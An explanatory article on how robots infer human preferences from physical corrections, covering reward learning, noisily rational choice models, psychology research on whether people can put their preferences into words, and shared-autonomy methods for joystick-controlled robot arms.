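# Physical corrections and the preferences people find hard to put into words

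## How a correction can be evidence of what someone wants

Learning from corrections is a branch of robotics and machine learning in which a machine infers what a person wants from the changes that person makes to its behaviour while it is acting. The person might push a robot arm, turn a steering wheel or take over the controls for a while. In a recurring example from the research, a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee across a table, close to an open laptop. The owner can say "keep the cup away from the laptop", or she can take hold of the arm and move it.

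Either the sentence or the push will probably save the laptop this time, but they give the robot different information for the next cup. The sentence names the object at risk without giving a distance, while the push puts the cup at a definite distance but could reflect a worry about either the laptop or the edge of the table. Experiments need to test whether the movement conveys something that the sentence could not. This is hard to settle because an owner who pushes without speaking may simply have found pushing quicker. Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, call wishes like this one (a glass of water should stay upright and clear of electronics) "often hard to describe and anticipate" before anyone knows where the robot will work. But that is as much a point about foresight as about words, since most owners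 could describe the problem perfectly well once the cup is next to the laptop.

For decades, engineers did not use a person's push on a robot as evidence of what the person wanted. Hogan's *Impedance Control* (1985) treated a robot arm and whatever it touches as one mechanical system. The resulting method makes the arm behave like a spring and damper centred on its planned path, so it gives way when someone pushes it and then returns. Later controllers could also stop the arm, let it go slack or move it along with the force. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues point out in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) that under all of these methods, the arm resumes its original plan as soon as the person lets go, so the person has to push again. Before 2017, Jain and colleagues had used people's adjustments to improve a robot's next attempt. That year, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues argued in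 *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* that a push is information about how the robot should do its task, and used it to change the rest of the motion under way. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* (2025), Bıyık writes that engineers used to count human interventions of all kinds as failures to minimise, but increasingly treat them as feedback.

### Features, weights and a score

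Most of this work treats a push as information about a reward function, which is a formula for scoring trajectories. A trajectory is the sequence of positions a machine passes through. In the simulated coffee scene in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), each trajectory is a list of 21 waypoints. The score depends on features, which are measurable aspects of a trajectory. Four matter in this scene: the cup's horizontal distance from the laptop, its height above the table, its distance from a person, and how upright it stays. The reward function usually multiplies each feature by a number, called its weight, and adds up the results. The robot can measure the features but isn't given the weights.

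A simple example uses two features, clearance from the laptop and height above the table, both measured in units of 10 cm. The robot plans to pass 10 cm from the laptop at a height of 20 cm. The owner's push moves the path out to 30 cm from the laptop and, because arms are awkward to push, also up to a height of 30 cm. Two possible owners would score these paths differently. One cares mainly about the laptop and puts a weight of 1 on clearance and −0.5 on height. The other mostly dislikes seeing a full cup high in the air and puts a weight of 0.2 on clearance and −1 on height.

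| Path | Clearance | Height | Score, laptop-minded owner | Score, height-minded owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's plan | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1.8 |
| After the push | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | −2.4 |

A robot can learn from the push only because the push makes things better for an owner who cares about the laptop and worse for one who cares about height.

Abbeel and Ng already assumed a weighted sum in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), for tasks such as driving, where it can be difficult to write down exactly how the different aims trade off. A driver can easily say that speed and following distance matter, but may find it harder to say how much speed to give up for an extra metre of distance, which is what the weights specify. So one thing a correction might add to a sentence is the size of a trade-off between things the person could name.

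### Inferring the weights from a choice

Ordinary planning starts from a reward function and looks for the behaviour that scores best. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), define inverse reinforcement learning as the reverse problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The answer is rarely unique, even when the behaviour is perfect. For example, a reward function that gives every trajectory the same score makes any behaviour optimal.

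And people are not optimal. They misjudge distances, and they push a bit too hard. The usual remedy is the noisily rational model, also known as the Boltzmann model, in which people choose better options more often without always choosing the best. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it in a form that covers nearly every kind of human feedback:

P(option) = exp(β × reward of that option) ÷ the sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

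The rationality coefficient, β, sets how reliably people pick the better option. At zero they choose at random, and at high values they almost always pick the better one. Jeon and colleagues also derive the formula by assuming that a person's choice is, on average, within a fixed margin of the best available. The exponential form is the distribution that assumes nothing else about the person's choices, and a wider margin means a lower β.

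In the cup example, suppose β is 1 and the owner has only two options, leaving the robot's plan alone or changing it to the pushed path. For the laptop-minded owner, the exponentials are exp(0) = 1 for the original plan and exp(1.5) ≈ 4.48 for the pushed path, so the chance of choosing the pushed path is 4.48 ÷ 5.48, or about 82%. For the height-minded owner, they are exp(−1.8) ≈ 0.17 and exp(−2.4) ≈ 0.09, so the chance is about 35%. These probabilities depend only on the gap between the two scores, so adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change them.

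The robot uses these probabilities to infer from a push which owner it has. Suppose it starts out thinking the two owners are equally likely. After one push, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the laptop-minded owner from 50% to 0.82 ÷ (0.82 + 0.35), or about 70%. A second identical push raises it to about 84%, if the two pushes count as independent evidence. Real systems use the same logic over a continuous range of weights, though a robot reacting to a push in real time needs a shortcut.

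The result depends heavily on β. With β at 3 instead of 1, the first push alone would have brought the probability to 87%. Someone has to choose β, usually without measuring it. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests the effect of a wrong choice, using simulated demonstrators in small grid worlds who ranged from random to optimal. Slightly underestimating the demonstrator's rationality appeared to do less damage than overestimating it. That seems right for pushes too, although the test didn't include any, because a high β turns every slip of the hand into firm evidence.

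A deeper worry is that using one fixed β assumes human errors scatter evenly around the right answer, when they often lean one way. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection about language model training, where the two-option version of the same formula turns people's choices between answers into a reward. For example, most people who are told about a politically active philosophy graduate called Linda think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which cannot be true. Horter and colleagues respond by lowering β for judgments that a language model flags as probably biased. With a robot arm, the bias can be physical. If pushing the arm sideways always lifts it a little too, averaging a hundred pushes won't remove the unwanted lift.

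### Corrections, demonstrations, comparisons and instructions

The formula requires a list of options, which differs between kinds of feedback. The list is often implicit, since nobody shows the owner all the pushes she might have given. Jeon and colleagues pair each list with a rule, which they call a grounding, that translates each option into robot trajectories, because only trajectories have scores.

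| Kind of evidence | What the person must do | What the person chooses from |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Perform the whole task, for example by guiding a passive arm from start to finish | Every trajectory the arm could follow |
| Correction | Watch the robot act, notice a problem and change part of the motion | Every change possible at that moment |
| Comparison | Watch two behaviours and pick one | The two on show |
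| Instruction | Put the wish into words | Every sentence they might have used |

Demonstrations take the most effort, because the person has to get the whole configuration of the arm right at every step. Jain and colleagues consider this extremely hard on arms with many joints. People also can't attend to everything at once. In an example from Merker and colleagues, someone teaching a robot to carry a knife through a kitchen steers well clear of the stove but is less consistent about keeping the blade away from people. Comparisons take very little effort, but each one gives the robot very little information, so it may need many.

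*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) treats a correction as covering only a snippet of the task, with the robot keeping both its own trajectory and the person's modification. The person picks the spot that needs fixing and leaves the rest alone. But people can only give a correction when the robot does something worth correcting in front of them, and the correction may give no evidence about large parts of the task. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world in which a robot has to get past a rug to a goal. A demonstration there is evidence that the goal is worth reaching, since the person could have gone elsewhere, but a correction is not, because every corrected path ends at the goal.

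Instructions have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Read literally, an instruction treats all trajectories that fit its words as equally good. "Keep the cup away from the laptop" fits a clearance of 20 cm or 60 cm, and it also fits a robot that never picks up the cup. Jeon and colleagues address the last case by considering what else the speaker could have said. An owner who wanted the robot to stay still would have told it to stay still. This reasoning helps much less with choosing between 20 and 60 cm, unless people reliably say "well away" when they mean 60.

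Unlike someone pushing the robot, though, a speaker chooses the topic. Bıyık reports that learning from spoken-style comments was almost twice as fast, in wall-clock time, as learning from comparisons. Users had to watch only one trajectory instead of two, and the aspect they chose to comment on was itself a clue to what they cared about. Speech can also express preferences that a push on the arm can't. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that a preference about where a cup should stand relative to a laptop concerns two objects, and moving the robot changes neither. They let people move the objects in a virtual scene, though people could also state the preference in a sentence.

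### Better than the old path

Suppose the robot has interpreted the push correctly and the owner does care about the laptop. The robot can safely infer that she prefers the new path to the old one, but not that she wants the cup exactly 30 cm away. Jain and colleagues base their method on this comparison between paths. Their users could drag a single waypoint of the arm's path to a better place, or scroll down a ranked list of simulated paths and click on the first that was better than the top-ranked path. They never had to produce the best path. Jain and colleagues compare this to web search, where people can easily click on a better result but struggle to name the ideal page for a query.

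We should expect corrections to stop short of the ideal because pushing takes effort. Losey and colleagues model this by subtracting a penalty for the person's effort from the reward. In the example above, the owner who cares about the laptop would have been even happier with the cup 40 cm out and 20 cm up. That path scores 3, while the path she pushed the robot into scores 1.5. A robot that treated her push as a demonstration would copy both the 30 cm clearance and the extra height she never wanted.

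Jain and colleagues call feedback α-informative if, on average, it closes at least a fraction α of the gap between the robot's current path and the best one, with an allowance for occasions when the person makes the path worse. The owner's push closed half the gap, so α here is 0.5. Jain and colleagues prove that a robot learning from such partial improvements reduces its average shortfall at the same long-run rate as one that receives optimal demonstrations. The proof assumes that the person keeps making corrections and that their true score is a weighted sum of features the robot can already measure.

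*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) studied 876 real corrections that 120 people made to a robot arm during pick-and-place trials. One method matched each corrected path to the robot's original path at 30 points and assumed only that the corrected version was better at each point. From these comparisons, a model inferred where in a 40 by 60 cm area the person wanted the arm to go. The model was trained with the true goals and tested on corrections it had not seen. Its predictions were scored by KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero for a perfect match. The point-by-point method averaged 0.07, while treating each correction as a single judgment about the whole path gave 0.70, so much of the useful detail lay in where along the path the two versions differed.

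Their results give less support to the weighted sum. When they replaced the small neural network that scored the features with a simple set of weights, the point-by-point figure worsened from 0.07 to 1.57. This may partly come from the particular features they chose, which described things like how directly the arm was heading for a goal, but it is still a reason to treat the weighted sum in the cup and laptop example as a first approximation. Wang and Fitzgerald did not use the learned model to control a robot, so their data don't show whether people would have needed to correct it less often afterwards.

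## Experiments on putting preferences into words

Corrections would help a robot even if people could have said everything they showed. A bolder argument for corrections is that people can't put some of their preferences into words at all, which could mean three different things. Suppose the owner of the coffee cup pushes the arm to where she wants it, then gets stuck when someone asks her for the rule. Perhaps no sentence of any length could state what she wants. Perhaps such a sentence exists, but she can't produce it because she lacks the vocabulary or doesn't know her own preference well enough. Or perhaps she could have stated it, given a minute and a tape measure, but pushing was quicker or more exact.

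The difference matters for any machine that people instruct only in language. If no sentence can express a preference, such a machine can never learn it. If the owner lacks the words or the self-knowledge to express it, better questions might help her. If pushing was just easier, she loses only some time and precision by using language.

### A path as a list of numbers

A robot stores whatever it learns from pushes as numbers, which someone could in principle write out. The claim that no sentence could state the preference is therefore false for robots, and it is the easiest of the claims to test. A path in Merker and colleagues' coffee scene has three coordinates for the cup at each of 21 waypoints, or 63 numbers, which anyone could read out in a couple of minutes. The four weights in that scene would take a few seconds. Writing the numbers out means rounding them, but the owner's preference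 presumably has limited precision too. If she would never notice a difference of a millimetre, rounding to the nearest millimetre loses nothing she cares about.

Nobody could produce or check such a list from their own experience. The owner doesn't see the cup's movement as coordinates, so she couldn't tell from the 63 numbers whether the path kept a comfortable distance from the laptop or went straight through a lamp. This limits the owner in practice, but not what sentences can express, and a simulator could draw the path for her to check. For a single distance, she doesn't need the list. She can say "ten centimetres further out", look at the result and say "a bit more".

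Words are much worse at describing a path that curves round the laptop while the wrist tilts to keep the cup level. A push might take two seconds, while a sentence might need every number on the list. This is a good argument that showing can be quicker. One can also calculate how much information a sentence and a push each carry, but even if sentences can carry a lot, that doesn't help someone who can't think of the right one.

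### Tacit knowledge and fine distinctions

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and called such knowledge tacit. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, take him to mean that people have skills they can't describe and make fine distinctions whose basis they can't state. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi worked out a rule that cyclists follow to keep their balance: for a given angle of tilt, they steer along a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of their speed. Cyclists don't know this rule, and learning it wouldn't keep a beginner upright.

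Tacit knowledge is something the knower can't state, though someone else might be able to. Polanyi noticed that the right question can bring some of it out. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he observed that people recognise a face among a thousand without being able to say how. But the police could get much of this knowledge from a witness by offering a large collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features to choose from.

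Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) separates knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. Ryle was arguing against the idea that people act intelligently by first consulting a rule and then applying it. People can consult a rule well or badly, so doing that intelligently would require a further rule, and so on without end. He gives the example of a witty person, who can make good jokes and spot bad ones without having a recipe for them. The distinction fits robot corrections less well than it might seem to, because wanting the cup away from the laptop isn't a skill. The owner does need skill to move a heavy arm to exactly the right place, and may not be good at it.

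A better argument for showing over telling starts from perception. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans asked whether people really have as many colour concepts as there are shades they can tell apart. This seems unlikely, since two reds can look different side by side even when the viewer has only one word, and one idea, for both. Diana Raffman extended the argument to memory in *Language, Music, and Mind* (1993) and later work. People can notice small differences when they compare two pitches or shades directly, but they can't recognise the same pitch or shade again later. If so, they can't form a lasting concept of it, let alone name it. John McDowell replied to Evans in *Mind and World* (1994) that someone looking at a sample can think of its colour as "that shade".

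The owner can do the same by holding the arm in place and saying "this far from the laptop", which is exact only because she is holding the arm. So the argument supports the claim that people lack words for some of what they perceive, at least when they have nothing to point at and no ruler. That isn't enough to make the case for corrections. The owner may be able to see a difference of one centimetre without caring about it, and if she can't remember yesterday's exact distance, today's push will probably miss it too.

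### Giving the wrong reasons

Psychologists have tested how well people can explain their own choices. Nisbett and Wilson set out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice. A similar study with 378 people and four different nightgowns also found a strong preference for the one on the right.

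People may have denied the influence of position because admitting it would sound silly, as Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. Embarrassment is less likely to explain the results of their experiment with word pairs. They had 81 students memorise a list that included pairs such as "ocean–moon", and later asked them to name, for example, a detergent. Students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such pairs, the share of students giving the expected answer doubled, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all of them could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned one when asked why they had given an answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. The students had the vocabulary to describe the influence, which was itself a pair of words, but they did not know it had affected them.

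Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for their reasons apply general theories about what usually matters instead of looking inward. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by giving women a long job application from a would-be counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant and then said how each detail had affected their ratings. Their accounts of how they had judged her intelligence correlated 0.94 with the real effects, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The correlation was −0.31 for how much they liked her, 0.14 for her sympathy and 0.11 for her flexibility. Other women, who guessed how such details would affect them without seeing an application, were about as accurate on every rating. Critics have since objected to the statistics,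 and a reanalysis of these data found signs that the women had some access to their own reasons.

Older studies of how people weigh factors in a judgment come closest to a robot's problem. Nisbett and Wilson discuss a 1971 review by Slovic and Lichtenstein of studies in which researchers asked professionals, mostly clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, how much they relied on factors such as a company's earnings. The researchers then calculated from the same people's judgments how much weight each factor had carried. Every study that allowed the comparison found serious discrepancies between the stated and calculated weights. Almost all of them also found some agreement, which Nisbett and Wilson attribute to training, because these professions teach explicit rules for weighing the evidence. Few people are taught how to weigh a laptop's safety against the height of a coffee cup, so a robot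 owner's stated weights would probably be less accurate than a stockbroker's. This is decent evidence that people don't know their own trade-offs well enough to state them exactly, though it doesn't show that they know nothing about them.

Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion is about reasons. They accept that people know their own feelings, evaluations and plans better than an observer does. So the owner could be right that she dislikes where the cup is but wrong about why. Her mistake wouldn't matter for this cup, but a robot needs the right reason to place the next one correctly. Nisbett and Wilson also allow that interrupting people in the middle of a choice, or coaching them, might produce more accurate reasons than asking them seconds or minutes afterwards. Someone who talks while correcting a robot is at least speaking during the choice.

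The stockings experiment is also evidence against trusting behaviour. A machine that inferred preferences from those shoppers' choices would have concluded that they liked the pair on the right best, although the pairs did not differ. The choices were as misleading as the explanations the same people gave within a minute or so. Poor verbal reports therefore don't by themselves show that what people do with their hands is more accurate.

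### When explaining changes the preference

Asking people for reasons can also change what they prefer. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students rate five strawberry jams and compared their ratings with those of experts. Before rating the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others gave reasons for choosing their university major. Students who hadn't analysed the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with a correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.11 for those who had. In a second study, 243 students chose courses, and those who analysed their reasons were less likely to choose the ones that earlier students had rated highly.

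These figures for the jams come from The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from a book by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks, who are sceptical of the jam study and of this whole area of research. Most of the students tasted all five jams before giving reasons for any of their opinions, so their memories of the jams may have blurred. Five people in an early version gave their reasons straight after each jam and agreed better with the experts, but five is too few to be conclusive. Students may also have adjusted their ratings to look consistent with what they had just written. Dewey's *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious* summarises the book as arguing that much of the evidence for unconscious influences on decisions fails to replicate.

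A simpler objection is that students are entitled to disagree with jam experts. Wilson raised it himself, and his next study let people judge their own choices. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues showed 43 women five posters. Two were paintings, a Monet and a Van Gogh, and three were humorous, including a photograph of a cat on a rope. About half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the others wrote about their studies and career plans. The experimenter then offered each woman a poster to take home and left the room while she chose. Of the women who hadn't given reasons, 20 of 21 took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had.

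About three weeks later, another experimenter phoned the women to ask whether they still had the poster, whether it was on the wall, whether they would keep it, how much they liked it and what price they would sell it for. On a scale combining their answers, with an average of about zero, the women who had given reasons scored −0.26 and the others 0.26. Wilson and colleagues think the appeal of a humorous poster is easy to put into words and the appeal of a Monet is not. This fits the women's written reasons, which on average included about twice as many for liking a humorous poster as for disliking it (1.95 against 0.92) but were more evenly split for the paintings (1.59 against 1.20). Their ratings then closely followed their reasons, with an average correlation of 0.93.

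This experiment gives the clearest support of any here for the claim that people can have a preference they lack the words for. But it is small, and it can't show whether people lacked the vocabulary or didn't know their own preferences. Women who had taken more art courses seemed less affected, which suggests that practice removes some of the problem, but the difference was not statistically reliable. The effect should also be weaker for simpler objects. Wilson and colleagues expect people to have little trouble explaining why they like a can opener, and a preference for keeping coffee a safe distance from a laptop is probably also easier to explain than a preference for a Monet.

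Asking people to explain their feelings caused the harm. Wilson and colleagues note that people who concentrate on their feelings without trying to explain them don't shift their attitudes in the same way. An owner who says "not there" or "I don't like that" is using words without giving reasons. But the women who gave reasons went on to pick up the wrong poster, so giving reasons affected their behaviour as well as their speech. If an owner has just talked herself into a bad explanation, her next push may follow it.

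### Describing a face

Research on faces tests memory, not preference, but psychologists have repeated it on a much larger scale. In the original experiment, by Schooler and Engstler-Schooler in 1990, people watched a video of a bank robbery and later tried to pick the robber out of a lineup of eight faces. Those who had first described him were 25% worse at this than those who had listed American states and capitals, an effect the psychologists named verbal overshadowing. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in many laboratories, following a plan fixed in advance. People were 16% less likely to pick out the robber if they described him 20 minutes after the video, but only 4% less likely if they described him straight away. So the effect is real but smaller than it first appeared, and it depends a lot on timing.

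It is less clear whether describing the robber worsens people's memory of him. Those who pick him less often may remember him less well, or they may just have become reluctant to pick anyone. Telling these apart requires some lineups that don't contain the culprit. *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses* (Holdstock, Dalton and colleagues, 2022) reports such a test with 2,000 people, who watched a man steal a handbag from a parked car. After 20 minutes of anagrams, half of them spent five minutes describing him and the rest listed capital cities. Describing him reduced correct identifications from 60% to 44% among adults under 31, and from 37% to 20% among those over 59. But it also reduced mistaken identifications and did not significantly change how well people could tell the thief from an innocent man, so it seems to have made them more cautious.

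Other evidence suggests that describing a face can make it harder to recognize. *Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy*, which presents a computer model of the effect, reports that in earlier experiments people who gave descriptions typically picked more wrong faces. Holdstock and colleagues also discuss a previous experiment, run with both kinds of lineup, in which describing the robber after a delay did make people worse at telling guilty from innocent. The delayed descriptions in that experiment mentioned fewer features that set the robber apart and more that fitted everyone in the lineup. The harm may therefore have come from vague descriptions rather than from the face being impossible to put into words.

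Describing a face can even help people recognize it later. Weatherford, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship*, showed 209 students a series of faces. After each face disappeared, the students spent 30 seconds either describing it or doing arithmetic. They were then tested on telling old faces from new ones, with zero meaning guessing. Students who only did arithmetic scored 0.41, and those who had described half the faces scored about 0.74. Students who wrote more about a face's features were more confident but no better at remembering when they had seen it. Those who wrote more about the person's apparent character, with comments like "runs a pizza shop", were better at it.

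The studies of faces therefore support the claim that people often lack good words for what they can recognise, but not the claim that no words could describe it. They also don't show how well people would correct a robot arm by pushing it. In the experiments with jams, posters and faces, people only had to rate or pick out something in front of them. Someone pushing an arm has to produce the path she wants, which is harder than recognising it, just as drawing a face is harder than picking it out of a lineup.

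## Inferring the target of a joystick-controlled robot arm

Someone steering a robot arm with a joystick also has to produce the path she wants, and with a cruder tool than her hands. A joystick controls two or three directions at a time, while the arm may have seven joints, so people often reach for an object in separate moves, first sideways, then forward, then down. Shared autonomy makes this easier by combining the person's input with the robot's planning. If the robot can infer from her joystick movements what she is reaching for, it can do much of the steering.

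The robot has far less to infer here than it did with the coffee cup. In the main experiments, it has to infer only which of two or three objects the person wants, not how she would like the arm to reach it.

### Predict first, then blend

*A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) describes assistance as two steps. The robot predicts what the person intends, then mixes its own movement with theirs.

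To predict the target, the robot calculates how inefficient the person's path would be for each object. In *Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) add the cost of the path so far to the lowest possible cost of finishing it, then compare the total with the lowest possible cost from the starting point. If the hand has swung far to the left, its path would be a very roundabout way to reach an object on the right, so that object's probability drops. The probability falls exponentially with the excess cost, as in the noisily rational model. A very simple cost function, the sum of squared velocities along the path, worked well in practice.

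The robot then plans a movement P towards the most likely object and combines it with the person's movement U:

movement = (1 − α) × U + α × P

α sets the robot's share of control, from none at 0 to full at 1. Usually α rises with the robot's confidence in its prediction, and the designer chooses how steeply. Timid assistance keeps α low even when the robot is confident, while aggressive assistance takes over as soon as confidence passes a threshold.

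Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee (2013), in *Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces*, compared the two with eight students, who steered a robot by moving their arms in front of a tracking camera. The target was always the farther of two objects. The researchers told the robot the right target in half the trials, and in the other half they let it predict the wrong one until the person had steered close to the right one. A wrong prediction added about 30 seconds, on tasks that took 28 seconds on average. Aggressive assistance was 19 seconds slower overall, but the test was unfair to it because the robot was wrong half the time. The researchers estimated that it would be faster if the robot were wrong in fewer than 16% of cases.

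The students mostly preferred whichever type of assistance was faster. But on easy tasks, when the robot predicted the target correctly, half of them preferred timid assistance. Some chose it even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control.

Whatever the setting of α, blending can be of little help on a cluttered table. The robot may not be able to tell which object the person wants until the hand has nearly reached it, and by then the person has done most of the steering.

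### Helping before the target is certain

If a canteen and a cup both stand at the far side of the table, moving the robot's hand forward helps whichever one the person wants. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) builds a method on this observation. It treats shared autonomy as a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which some relevant facts are hidden. The robot can measure its arm's position but has to infer the target from the joystick input, and it looks for the movement with the best expected outcome.

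The cost function in their experiment has two terms. The first builds up for as long as the robot's hand is away from the target. The second penalises the robot by the square of the difference between its action and the person's command. So the formula gives some weight to the person's control, but the designers chose how much.

To infer the target, the robot needs the probability of each joystick movement given each possible target. The noisily rational formula gives this probability, with β set to 1 and the reward equal to minus the cost. The cost covers the movement and everything left to do afterwards. In a simplified example, the canteen is ahead to the left, the cup is ahead to the right, and the person can push the stick in three directions.

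| Joystick movement | Cost if she wants the canteen | Cost if she wants the cup | Probability if canteen | Probability if cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 2 | 46% | 17% |
| Forward | 1.2 | 1.2 | 37% | 37% |
| Right | 2 | 1 | 17% | 46% |

If the robot initially gives each object a 50% probability and she pushes left, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the canteen to 0.46 ÷ (0.46 + 0.17), or about 73%. A second push to the left would raise it to 88%, if the costs stay roughly the same. A push forward would have left it at 50%, since people are equally likely to push forward whichever object they want.

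Javdani and colleagues update the probabilities from the joystick inputs alone, because once the robot is helping, it partly determines the arm's path. If it counted that path as evidence, its own drift towards the canteen would raise its estimate of the probability that she wanted the canteen.

Choosing the best movement exactly is intractable, because the robot would have to plan for every input the person might give later and everything it might learn from each one. Under hindsight optimisation, the robot instead plans as if it will learn the target immediately after its next movement, so it only has to average each movement's cost across the possible targets, weighted by their current probabilities. At 50–50, going forward has an expected cost of 1.2 and going left 1.5, so the arm moves forward before there is any evidence about the target. After one push to the left, the expected cost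 of going left falls to 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 2, or about 1.27, still slightly worse than forward. After the second push it falls to 1.12, and left becomes the better choice. These figures leave out the penalty for overriding the person, which would probably make the arm go left after the first push, because the difference is so small.

A robot using this shortcut never moves just to gather information, such as by edging towards the cup to see whether she objects. Javdani and colleagues count that as an advantage, since people would probably find such movements annoying. They also assume the person is happy with any workable grip on the object. In one of their illustrations, a ball can be grasped in 16 ways, and the robot heads for whichever grip is easiest to reach from where the hand is. Someone who wanted to lift a cup by its handle would have to steer against the robot. In 2018 the group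 extended the framework to people and robots working side by side.

### Faster, but not better liked

Javdani and colleagues compared their method with blending in a study of 10 people, all with some robotics experience. A canteen, a block and a cup stood on a table, and each person picked up each object once with each system. One joystick moved the hand horizontally, another moved it up and down, and a button closed it. Both systems estimated the target in the same way but used the estimate differently.

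People finished faster and used the joysticks less with hindsight optimisation than with blending. If the two systems were equal, differences at least this large would occur 0.6% of the time for speed and 2.1% of the time for joystick use. But people gave blending an average of 4.9 out of 7 for how much they would like to use it, and hindsight optimisation 4.1. Asked to choose on a scale from 1 for blending to 7 for hindsight optimisation, they averaged 2.9. With only 10 people, neither preference result is statistically reliable. The study shows that saving time didn't lead people to favour hindsight optimisation, but it doesn't establish that they preferred blending.

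Hindsight optimisation was faster because it helped from the first moment, while blending did nothing until the robot's hand was within a set distance of an object. People using blending therefore had full control over the first part of every reach, which may be what they liked about it.

In the recordings, some of those who preferred hindsight optimisation let the arm do most of the moving and touched the stick only to redirect it, so their inputs had become corrections. One of them never pushed along one of the horizontal directions, because the arm was already going that way. People who preferred blending often steered against the arm. In one case, Javdani and colleagues also worked out what the robot would have done had it known the target for certain, and the person's inputs opposed that too. The robot's way of reaching the object was wrong for this person, and greater certainty about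 the target would not have fixed it. Later research, on people pushing a robot arm that carries a cup, tries to infer how a task should be done.

People felt less in control with hindsight optimisation, but the gap was smaller when they rated whether the robot had done what they wanted. Apparently people can get the movement they wanted and still mind that they didn't make it themselves. A reward function that scores only trajectories can't represent this, because the path is the same whoever produces it. The penalty for overriding the person can represent it, but Javdani and colleagues used the same penalty for everyone, and their users evidently differed in how much they minded being overridden.

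It's less clear that people valued control for its own sake. They may have disliked being surprised. One user complained of unplanned movements, and another disliked the system at first but came to prefer it slightly after learning how it behaved. In the earlier study by Dragan and colleagues, some people followed the aggressive robot's lead and thought its motion matched their own very well. They had lost control too, but had nothing to complain about because they didn't realise it.

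People other than the 10 roboticists have shown the same pattern. Dragan and colleagues cite an experiment in which users with spinal cord injuries, the kind of people assistive arms are for, preferred to operate a robot manually despite the greater mental effort. Javdani and colleagues point out, however, that manual control took the users no extra time. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, found that giving the robot more autonomy improved performance but reduced people's sense of agency, meaning their experience of controlling what happens. A robot built only to minimise time and effort would take more control than some users want to give it.

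### Systems that put the target into words

In the 2015 experiment, the robot had a fixed list of three objects. Newer systems generate the list with a vision-language model, which is trained on both images and text. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses one such model to list plausible actions in the scene, such as pouring pasta into a pot. A second model picks the most likely action from the list based on the person's recent steering. The robot runs this process several times in parallel, and if enough of the answers agree, it announces its guess aloud. The person presses a key to accept or reject the guess, and if they accept, the robot does the action by itself.

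General knowledge about kitchens helps a lot here. When someone moves a jar of pasta towards a laptop and a cooking pot, a method based on distance will choose the laptop if it is closer. Liu and colleagues tested 13 people on three household tasks with several steps each. With CASPER, people succeeded 88.9% of the time and took 218.5 seconds on average, compared with 76.4% and 256 seconds when they steered without help. Two older methods, which guess the target from distance or from the history of the hand's movement, lowered success to 40.3% and 45%, far below what people achieved without help.

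People also rated CASPER above unaided steering on every question about satisfaction. This seems to differ from Javdani and colleagues' result, possibly because CASPER takes over only after the person agrees, so she gives up control in a single decision and doesn't have to share the joystick with a machine. But CASPER was also better at the tasks and did much more of the work, and the study didn't separate these explanations.

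*Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lets people use speech and a joystick together. The person says what she wants, and a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements, carries it out. When the robot's hand is about to grasp or release something, the robot passes control to the joystick, and she can also step in whenever she likes. The robot treats her joystick command as an imprecise measurement of the movement she intends and combines it with the range of movements that the model predicts are likely. It does this with Bayes' rule, applied here to movements instead of objects.

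Seventeen novices used the system to rearrange a table to match a photograph, which involved tasks such as opening a drawer and putting a pen in a cup.

| | Speech only | Joystick only | Speech and joystick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the five jobs completed | 13.7% | 96.3% | 91.3% |
| Average time | Always ran out (7 minutes) | 305.9 seconds | 324.5 seconds |

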